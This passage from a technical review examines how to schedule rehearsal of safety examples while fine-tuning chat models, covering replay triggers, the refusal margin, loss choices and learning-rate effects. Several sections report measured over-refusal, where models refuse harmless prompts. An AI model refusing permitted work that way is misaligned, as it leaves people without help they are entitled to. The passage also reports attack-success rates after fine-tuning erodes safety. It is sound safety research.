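Intervals can matter only if examples reappear. The paper's appendix gives a batch size of 512 and one pass through 31,729 new Wikipedia examples, which takes about 77 updates at about 410 new examples per batch. Those updates have room for only about 7,900 of the 31,729 old examples, so at least three-quarters of the old examples never appear.

Every example becomes due within the first few updates and stays due until the program picks it. The program therefore almost always draws at random from nearly the whole collection, much as uniform replay does. If the runs matched this description, SuperMemo-2's intervals are unlikely to explain a 24-point difference.

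The paper's timing figures imply about 104 updates, which would leave room for about 10,600 old examples, only a third of the total. But those figures also imply 4,096 tokens per update, only enough for two full-length examples, so they probably come from a different setup. The main runs may have been longer than described, since the stated warmup of 200 updates is longer than a 77-update run. The researchers have not released their code or logs, so outsiders can't check.

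A test of the starting ease raises the same doubt. Ease affects the gap between reviews only from the third successful review onward, and with one pass through the code examples, fewer than one in ten would reach a third. Yet lowering the starting ease from 2.5 to 1.5 reduced average accuracy on questions about code from 22.6% to 13.2%. Either the runs differed from the description or results varied widely from run to run.

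Safety examples are few enough to repeat, but the rule would still need changing. In the running example, a safety example graded 4 every time would be due at updates 0, 1, 7, 22, 60, 155, 393 and 988. The 500 examples would therefore need 4,000 presentations, most of them in the first 60 updates, but the budget is only 1,500. The program would soon have a long backlog and again be choosing almost at random. A much longer first gap would avoid this.

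### Earlier searches for a replay schedule

Researchers had already studied adaptive replay in small image classifiers. In *Learn the Time to Learn*, Klasson, Kjellström and Zhang (2022) trained a network on five tasks in sequence, each with a different pair of handwritten digits. The network could replay ten stored images from the first task during only one of the later tasks. Average accuracy at the end was highest when the replay came during the last task. The experiment varied the timing of replay while keeping the stored images the same, but replay during the last task may have worked best just because it was closest to the final test.

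Klasson and colleagues then used a search program to find good replay schedules by training the network many times. That would take too much computation in ordinary use, so they also tried a simple trigger, which replayed an old task when its accuracy fell below a set fraction of its best. On a sequence of tasks made from 100 image categories, the trigger led to 57.3% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for replaying all old tasks equally. But choosing the mix of old tasks at random led to 53.8%, so only about 3.5 points of the gain can be due to detecting forgetting. With larger replay memories, equal replay beat the trigger, which they took as a sign that the trigger's threshold needs careful tuning.

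They also trained a separate program to choose what to replay based on the network's current accuracy. On images unlike those it was trained on, the program did better than equal replay on one set (92.6% vs. 91.5%) but worse on another (92.1% vs. 92.8%). A rule tuned on one model and task may therefore not suit another customer's data.

### A trigger for safety replay

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming, with about 938 updates for each subject. After each subject, they tested the model on 200 harmful requests from the public HarmBench set. If its refusal rate had fallen by more than 5% of the starting value, they trained it for another 200 updates on a mixture of safety examples and data from the current subject.

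The safety score in the table averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Version | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuning without protection | 43.6 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 |
| SafeAnchor without the trigger | 83.7 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 |

Most of the protection comes from gradient projection, which removes from each task update the part that would move the weights in directions important for safety. The trigger adds only 1.5 points, but it led to replay after just three of the 15 subjects across five runs.

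The reported trigger values don't fit the final scores. Guo and colleagues define the trigger by refusal rate but set its limit at 86.8, which is 95% of the starting safety score. Two of the five runs had a replay after programming and reached about 89. For all five to average 85.2, the other three must have averaged about 82.7. That is well below the limit and should have triggered a replay, but those runs had none. The trigger must have used a different measure from the final score.

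The experiment also doesn't test the same amount of safety replay at fixed times. Three replays of 200 updates over 15 subjects average 40 updates per subject. Running 40 safety updates after every subject would show whether waiting for a drop works better than replaying on a fixed schedule.

Testing once every 938 updates is also too infrequent to guide rehearsal within a single run. In the running example, the only test would come after all the task training, so the developer could only rehearse at the end or skip rehearsal. To react sooner, a developer needs a signal that takes little compute to measure and changes before the model stops refusing.

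### The refusal margin

One candidate is the refusal margin, *m*, which is the model's logit (raw output score) for a refusal minus its logit for a compliant answer. In a chat model, a developer could measure it at the first token of the response. If refusing and complying were the only two possibilities, the probability of refusing would be 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

| Refusal margin | Probability of refusing |
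|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 12% |

The margin can shrink by half while the refusal rate falls by less than one percentage point, so a test that only counts refusals would not detect the loss.

A toy experiment from June 2026 showed such a hidden decline. A researcher taught a small transformer an ordinary skill and a refusal behavior, then trained it on an unrelated task. In three runs with different random seeds, refusal collapsed after 210, 300 and 2,000 updates. The margin began at about 10 and shrank much more regularly, halving every 40 to 150 updates.

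The shape of the decline may explain why the collapse was so hard to predict. If the margin halves every 100 updates, it is 1.25 after 300 updates and about 0.3 after 500. By then it is changing so slowly that small fluctuations determine when it crosses zero. Rehearsing when the margin reaches 5 would avoid this unpredictable stretch.

The experiment is weak evidence about real chat models because it used only three seeds and one artificial refusal behavior, and the researcher noticed the smooth decline only afterward. An alarm based on other internal signals, with limits fixed in advance, went off at update 60 in all three runs, well before refusal collapsed. But the ordinary skill had already deteriorated by update 20, so the alarm came too late to protect it. When the new task used a different vocabulary, the alarm still went off in all three runs, although refusal collapsed in only one.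 Two of the original runs ended with a margin of about 1 even though refusal had collapsed, so a developer can't assume that a positive margin is safe. Some third output may have scored higher than both refusal and compliance.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Qwen3-8B. While fine-tuning it on 5,000 harmless examples, they measured how far its weights had moved in the direction that training on harmful answers would take them. Most of this movement came early, when the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the movement had slowed.

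In other models, refusal declines with less warning. In the runs that Cao and colleagues tracked, attack success rose fastest in the first 25 updates, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which refusal dropped sharply within five updates. These findings would be compatible if prompts start with different margins, because the model would soon comply with prompts whose margins are near zero and keep refusing the others for much longer. A developer could check this by recording each prompt's margin before fine-tuning.

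### Other internal signals

Measuring the loss on safety examples takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes it at each rehearsal. But the loss is an average over the whole answer, and Guo and colleagues cite research showing that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Suppose a refusal has 50 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 95% and each of the others 80%. Its perplexity is 1.25. If the probability of the first token falls to 5%, the model will rarely begin this refusal, but the perplexity rises only to 1.32, and Spaced Repetition Training would still give the example a perfect grade.

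Measures of internal change could instead raise false alarms. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that fine-tuning shifted the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, in all three models tested, with the largest shifts early in training. But fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested publicly available fine-tuned models from the Llama-3.2-1B family. One scored 14 points lower on safety than Meta's chat version, and another scored 6 points higher. If the direction shifts whenever a model is fine-tuned, a shift alone can't show whether safety has fallen. FOREVER's weight-change clock has the same limitation.

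The margin is more closely tied to the answer, but it needs two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless but harmful-looking, because a model that refused everything would never set off a trigger based on harmful prompts alone. On the harmless set, the margin should be negative, and a rise toward zero should trigger rehearsal of helpful answers. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing safety loss, likewise reports over-refusal separately.

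### The cost of checking and false alarms

Each safety test in the SafeAnchor experiments took 4.8 minutes, because the model had to write 200 answers and another model had to judge them. Training on one subject took two hours and seven minutes. Testing every 25 updates would mean 37 tests per subject, which would take nearly three hours, longer than the training.

Measuring the refusal margin takes less computation because the model doesn't have to write an answer. An update takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on the same examples, so an update on 16 examples takes about as much as running the model on 48. Measuring the margin on 200 prompts of similar length would therefore take about as much computation as four updates. Doing this every 25 updates would add about 17% to the run's total computation, and using 50 prompts instead would add about 4%.

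Frequent tests also cause false alarms. Suppose a model's true refusal rate stays at 91.4%, and each test uses 200 new prompts. The measured rate would fall below the 86.8% limit by chance in a little over 1% of tests. Over 37 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Using the same prompts every time reduces this noise. Requiring two low results in a row also reduces false alarms, but it delays the response.

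Ung and colleagues found that models forget some safety information much more than the rest, which a trigger based on the overall refusal rate can miss. If the prompts cover ten kinds of harm equally and refusal of one kind drops from 91% to 50%, the overall rate falls by about 4 points, which is not enough to trigger rehearsal. Each category may therefore need its own limit, but smaller groups of prompts give noisier results and so more false alarms.

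### Tuning to the check

If the model rehearses the same prompts that the developer uses to check it, it may learn those answers while losing its refusals on other prompts. The measured margin would recover and rehearsal would stop, but the developer wouldn't notice the loss. Rehearsal, checking and final evaluation therefore need separate prompts. The SafeAnchor experiments kept the safety examples separate from the checking prompts. However, the checks and the final evaluation both used 200 HarmBench requests, and the paper doesn't specify whether they were the same ones.

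Separate prompts don't remove the problem entirely. If a check gives a high result by chance, the program skips rehearsal that the model may need. A developer who tries several limits and keeps the one with the best results on the checking prompts is also fitting the schedule to those prompts. Klasson and colleagues dealt with this by choosing schedules on one set of images and reporting accuracy on another.

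### Comparing a trigger with a fixed schedule

A trigger also makes it harder to hold the rehearsal budget fixed. Suppose the one-number memory described earlier gets 90 task updates and at most 10 safety updates. If a safety update follows whenever *w* falls below 0.5, this uses up all 10 by the 48th task update, and *w* ends at 0.07. With a threshold of 0.3, it uses nine, and *w* ends at 0.35. Evenly spaced safety updates leave it at 0.40. Forgetting in this memory is completely regular, so the developer learns nothing new by checking it. A trigger is more likely to help when the damage comes in bursts or varies between customers' data.

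A yoked control, a method from psychology, could test whether the checks themselves help. One model rehearses whenever its margin falls below the limit. A second model, trained on the same kind of data in a different order, rehearses at the same updates as the first, regardless of its own margin. Both get the same amount of rehearsal at the same learning rates. If they refuse equally well over many such pairs, the checks were useful only for finding a good timetable, and later runs on similar data can follow that timetable without them. If the first model does better, it helps to time rehearsal by the model's own forgetting.

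## Does timing matter next to amount, training loss and learning rate?

Experiments have found only small differences between rehearsal schedules. Growing gaps between rehearsals beat equal gaps by 1.6 points in FOREVER's tests, and mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data beat grouping them in blocks by 5.1 points in one of the Lisa experiments. In both cases, something other than timing could explain the difference. Changing the number of safety examples, the training loss or the learning rate can change attack success by 11 to 46 points. Training on a few safety examples after a run can also repair most of the damage. A developer might therefore leave the safety examples shuffled and work on these other factors instead.

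### How many safety examples, and which ones

Developers rarely publish the data they used for safety training, so in *GR-SAP*, researchers had each chat model write its own safety examples. The model wrote risky requests on 38 topics and answered them, and the researchers replaced its unsafe answers with refusals. They then fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including school mathematics and medical questions. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to an average of 6.3% of test prompts when fine-tuned without safety examples, and 0.6% when safety examples made up 10% of the training data. For Mistral, the figure fell from 45.5% to 13.7%.

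The researchers settled on 10% after trying shares of up to 30% with two of the models. That was enough to protect refusal, and larger shares usually made the models less safe. For example, after training on school mathematics, Llama 3 gave harmful answers on one test 0.9% of the time with a 10% share and 8.1% of the time with a 30% share. The researchers suggest that too much added data introduces noise.

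Another possibility is that the best examples ran out. When enough were available, half of the safety data consisted of requests that the model had first answered unsafely, paired with the new refusals. The 38 topics yielded about 19,500 requests before filtering, and usually fewer than 10% of the model's answers were unsafe. Making safety data 30% of the mathematics run would require about 1,075 of these corrected examples. If there were fewer, most of the extra safety data would have shown the model answers it already gave.

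Most of the reduction in harmful answers came from correcting the examples. With safety examples held at a 10% share, Llama 3 gave harmful answers an average of 6.0% of the time when the researchers left the unsafe answers in, 5.0% when they removed them and 0.6% when they replaced them with refusals. At the same share, using answers labeled as safe from BeaverTails, a public dataset, raised the figure to 31.6%, five times as high as with no safety examples.

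In their Alpaca runs, Pham and colleagues varied how many safety examples they used and how they chose them. The table shows attack success with randomly chosen safety examples and with refusals spread evenly across categories of harm. Without any safety examples, attack success was about 58%.

| Safety examples | Random | Selected refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
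| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped most at 100 and 150 examples. The 150 selected refusals worked about as well as 200 random examples would have, judging by the neighboring figures. By 500 examples, the advantage was less than one point.

Their main model, Llama 2 7B, appears to be the version without chat training, so the table may mostly show how quickly a model learns to refuse. A model that already refuses well may need far fewer examples. Alssum and colleagues first trained the same base model on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics mixed with some harmful data. With their preferred method, which matches the safe model's stored output scores, attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250.

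That comparison may test repetition more than amount. The standard form of this method draws from the stored examples at every update, however many there are. If this experiment did too, cutting the store from 250 examples to 50 left the total amount of rehearsal unchanged and made each example return five times as often. In that case, seeing less variety at shorter gaps lowered the model's safety by only about one point.

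### Two ways to learn from the same examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado held the safety examples fixed and changed the loss. They fine-tuned chat models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one task after another, and shuffled the same 500 safety examples into each task. The loss had three parts:

L = L_task + β L_answer + α L_match

L_answer is the ordinary loss for imitating the safe answer supplied with each example. L_match is the average squared difference between the model's current and original output scores on that answer. Setting α or β to 1 includes the corresponding loss, and setting it to 0 removes it.

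The table gives averages over three task orders. The over-refusal test used 500 difficult harmless prompts.

| Training | Mistral-7B attack success | Mistral-7B over-refusal | Llama-3-8B attack success | Llama-3-8B over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Task loss only | 71.2% | 4.9% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Imitating safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
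| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Compared with the original Mistral, imitation lowered attack success by 51.1 points but raised over-refusal by 53.4. Matching lowered attack success by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by only 5.1. The two losses differed this much even though the researchers had kept only examples the original model already handled properly, so it refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one among the 500.

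The original Mistral complied with about half of the harmful test prompts, and so did a model trained to match it. The original Llama refused most of the difficult harmless prompts. Task training alone nearly eliminated these refusals, while matching preserved them. Alssum and colleagues, by contrast, took the stored scores from a model that had just completed safety training. Matching those scores reduced attack success from 66.0% to 0.5% after harmless mathematics training and from 46.4% to 0.5% after programming training. Matching is therefore a good choice only if the developer wants to keep the original model's behavior.

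The comparison doesn't show how the two losses would perform at equal strength. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged L_answer separately from the task loss within each batch, so with β set to 1, a batch's only safety example carries as much weight as all its task examples combined. L_match is an average over every token in the vocabulary, so setting α to 1 doesn't give it a comparable weight. They tried no other values of α and β, and a smaller β might have kept much of the safety with less over-refusal.

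### The cost in over-refusal

The models trained with imitation became too cautious, even though 150 of the 500 safety examples were helpful answers to harmless prompts. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with imitation. It was 4.5% with matching and 10.5% with both.

A larger share of helpful answers reduces over-refusal. For Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried 250 refusals and 250 helpful answers with both losses turned on. In the two task orders they tested, over-refusal on the difficult prompts fell by 11 and 15 points, while attack success rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points. Mistral still refused about half of those prompts.

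Task scores don't show this over-refusal. Mistral's final programming score was between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever loss it was trained with, including the task loss alone. A customer who checked only the programming results couldn't tell a model that refuses 4% of difficult harmless prompts from one that refuses 66%.

Alssum and colleagues found a smaller increase in over-refusal. When a tenth of the task data was harmful, matching stored scores led the model to refuse 9% to 16% of harmless prompts, compared with about 1% after unprotected fine-tuning. A method that used no safety examples but kept the model's internal activity on task prompts close to the safe model's led to only 1% to 3% over-refusal, with similarly low attack success. But it failed when the harmful share reached 20%, as attack success rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for matching.

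### Task order and the refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained models on the three tasks in all six possible orders. With the task loss alone, the final attack success rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama. It was highest when science questions came last. Training Llama on science questions first raised its attack success rate to only 10.4%, but the final rate averaged 47.7% across the two orders that ended with science questions.

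With rehearsal using both losses, the range narrowed to 6.2–8.8% for Mistral and 0.8–2.1% for Llama. This is the best evidence in these studies that timing is secondary. Reordering the task data had made a difference of more than 30 points for Llama, but it made almost none once the model rehearsed throughout. However, the safety examples were evenly mixed in every order, so the result supports rehearsing steadily more than it supports the view that the timing of rehearsal doesn't matter.

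The same experiments give another reason to doubt that a shift in the refusal direction is a good trigger for rehearsal. The researchers measured how closely each Mistral model's refusal direction matched the original model's, where 1 means the directions are identical. The similarity was 0.976 after matching and 0.718 after imitation, although imitation made the model much safer. Training on the tasks alone gave almost the same value as imitation, 0.737, but with an attack success rate of about 70%. A trigger based on this measure would not have separated the safest model from the least safe one.

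Removing the direction from a model's internal activity gave equally mixed results. In Llama, it eliminated 71% of refusals after matching but only 6% after imitation. The model trained by imitation must have been refusing mostly in some other way, perhaps through a different direction or one in another layer.

### Safer settings without safety examples

Some of the damage may come from poor training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. With standard settings, attack success was 16.0%. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of gradient accumulation steps. The best combination reduced attack success to 4.6% without any safety examples, and the model's conversation score rose slightly.

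Rehearsal with randomly drawn safety examples led to a rate of 4.8%, so better settings alone worked as well as rehearsal. On Alpaca, the rate was 18.5% with standard settings, 9.8% with rehearsal and 8.1% with the best settings. Kim and colleagues did not report a run that combined the best settings with rehearsal, so it is unclear how much rehearsal would add.

The gains were weaker on harder tests. The main test counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". When another model judged the answers to prompts designed to get around refusals, the best settings lowered attack success only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The score on harmless prompts also fell, from 80.5 to 74.8, so over-refusal can rise even when the training data contains no safety examples.

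Kim and colleagues suggest that large or noisy updates push a model out of a region of weights where it behaves safely. They found that adding random noise to the weights destroyed refusal before it did much harm to general ability. Lower learning rates and larger batches should help the model stay in that region. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also reports that harmfulness rises with the learning rate, then levels off above 0.00005. With 100 especially damaging Dolly examples, harmfulness was highest at batch sizes of 10 to 20, which includes the 16 used in the running example.

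Kim and colleagues' own method averages the weights over the course of training:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ

Here θ is the current set of weights, θ_avg is the running average, which starts from the original model, and η sets how much of the old average remains at each update. With η at 0.25, attack success fell to 2.7% on Dolly. At 0.01 it was 10.2%. At 0.4 it was zero, but the conversation score dropped from 4.3 to 3.3. Averaging only once every 10 updates led to an attack success rate of 12.7%.

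The formula doesn't explain why this works so well. With η at 0.25, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after 10 updates, so the average is nearly identical to the current model. Restarting each update from the average wouldn't help much either, because that is equivalent to lowering the learning rate by a quarter. Kim and colleagues also say the method draws on the original weights during updates. The results would be easier to explain if their software kept pulling the model back toward those weights.

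### What random mixing leaves untested

None of these experiments compared rehearsal schedules. The researchers shuffled the safety examples into the task data or drew them at random during the run, so their models rehearsed refusal every few updates until the end. Amount and training loss had large effects under that schedule, but the experiments can't show how much harm a different schedule could do. Ung and colleagues found that models forgot more of their safety tuning when it came before another task instead of after it.

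If frequent rehearsal up to the end is already close to the best schedule, timing would matter little among sensible schedules, but a developer could still lose a lot by switching to something like the all-first schedule.

Training curves from *GR-SAP* hint that safety examples might be less necessary later in fine-tuning. When Llama 3 was trained on mathematics without safety examples, its rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 10.5% to 21.5% in the first 3,000 steps, then only to 22.9% by step 7,000. With safety examples, the rate was below 1% by step 3,000 and stayed there. The later safety examples may have been essential to keep it there, or many of them may have been unnecessary. A run that stopped using safety examples at step 3,000 would show which.

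### How amount changes what timing can do

We can compare timing with amount by asking how many extra safety examples a better schedule is worth. Suppose it makes each example 20% more effective. In Pham and colleagues' runs with random examples, 100 examples would then work like 120, which would lower attack success by about 4.5 points. 500 examples would work like 600, but attack success would fall by only about 0.3 points. A timing experiment that uses many safety examples could therefore easily show no effect from a schedule that would matter with fewer.

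Two studies on the order of other training data are consistent with this, though neither measured safety. *Architecture-Agnostic Curriculum Learning for Document Understanding* (2026) reports no significant difference between orders on a task where every version scored about 95%, and attributes this to the scores being close to the maximum. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a pretraining study, models that saw selected data in a planned order did better than models that saw the same data shuffled.

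Pham and colleagues used batches of 128, so with 50 safety examples about 73% of batches contained none, while with 1,000 nearly every batch contained some. The shorter gaps probably explain little of the improvement, since even with 50 examples the average wait between rehearsals was less than four updates. An experimenter could test this by putting all 1,000 examples into about a quarter of the batches. If the improvement came from the amount, attack success should stay near 7%.

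### How the loss changes what timing can do

With the matching loss, the 94 safety updates at the start of the all-first schedule would leave the model practically unchanged. At that point the model's output scores are the same as the stored ones, so the difference between them and its gradient are both zero. Matching becomes useful only after task training has moved the model away from its original behavior. Imitation can still change the model at the start, because the supplied answers differ from the ones it would have written.

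*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes the same difficulty for a loss that limits how far a model can drift from its original answers. The model has not yet drifted at the first update, so the task data could break refusal before the limit takes effect. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates to keep them small.

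The way the software averages the loss can also create a false timing effect. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's calculation, one safety example among 15 task examples carries half the weight of the combined imitation and task loss. In a batch of 16 safety examples, each carries only a sixteenth. In the running example, about 807 updates include a safety example when the data is mixed, but only 94 do when safety examples have their own batches. If the software processes each batch of 16 as a whole, switching from mixing to blocks therefore cuts the total weight on safety by a factor of more than eight. Mixed rehearsal might then look better only because it gives safety more total weight. Giving every safety example the same fixed weight would prevent this.

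### Timing under a falling learning rate

The clearest evidence that timing depends on another setting comes from pretraining. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens. A tenth of the data was rich in code, and they placed it in a different tenth of the run for each of 10 models. They did this with several learning-rate schedules.

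When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, the code data worked best shortly before the drop. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the data worked best near the end, slightly before the final updates. The best placement also beat mixing the same data randomly and evenly through the run. In this setting, timing therefore made a difference even with the amount and loss fixed.

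To predict the best time, Bergsma and colleagues measured how well a finished model did on each batch it had seen during training. They found that the benefit of a batch at point *t*, where *t* runs from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, is roughly proportional to:

c(t)ᵖ · tᵐ

Here c(t) is the share that an update at that point contributes to the final weights, given the learning rate and weight decay. The second factor reflects how later training makes early updates less useful. The exponents *p* and *m* come from fitting the formula to measured runs.

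Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a learning rate and weight decay that together remove only about 0.1% of an early update by the end of one task. The first factor therefore follows the learning rate, which a cosine schedule reduces to less than 3% of its peak for the last tenth of the run. If both exponents were 1, the best time for a single block of safety examples would be about 42% of the way through. If *m* were 2 instead, it would be about 55%. With a constant learning rate, the best time is the end for any positive *m*. These exponents are only illustrations, and nobody has fitted the formula to refusal.

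*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a fixed budget of special data. In its mathematical model, putting all of that data last is best when the learning rate is constant, but may not be when it falls steeply. Under further assumptions, the best schedule for long runs starts with general data, moves through a mixture and ends with the special data. In experiments, results were best when the learning rate started to fall only after the special data had entered training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that did slightly worse when the last 10% of a cosine schedule contained more high-quality data, perhaps because the learning rate was too low for the model to adapt. Kotha and Liang found that their gains from reordering data depended on choosing the right learning-rate schedule.

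All four studies concern learning from new text in pretraining, and most judge timing only by performance on the special data. A chat model rehearsing refusals has less to learn about refusing, but it also has to learn the customer's task. The learning rate still affects the size of an update in the same way, so a schedule that is best for one fine-tuning run may not be best for another.

A developer can reduce this dependence by choosing a schedule with a higher final learning rate. In the *GR-SAP* runs, the learning rate warmed up over the first 10% of training and then decayed only to half its peak. With such a schedule, the learning rate in the running example would average about 46% of its peak over the first 94 updates and about 50% over the last 94. The total learning rates for all-first and all-last rehearsal would then be nearly equal instead of differing by a factor of more than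 100.
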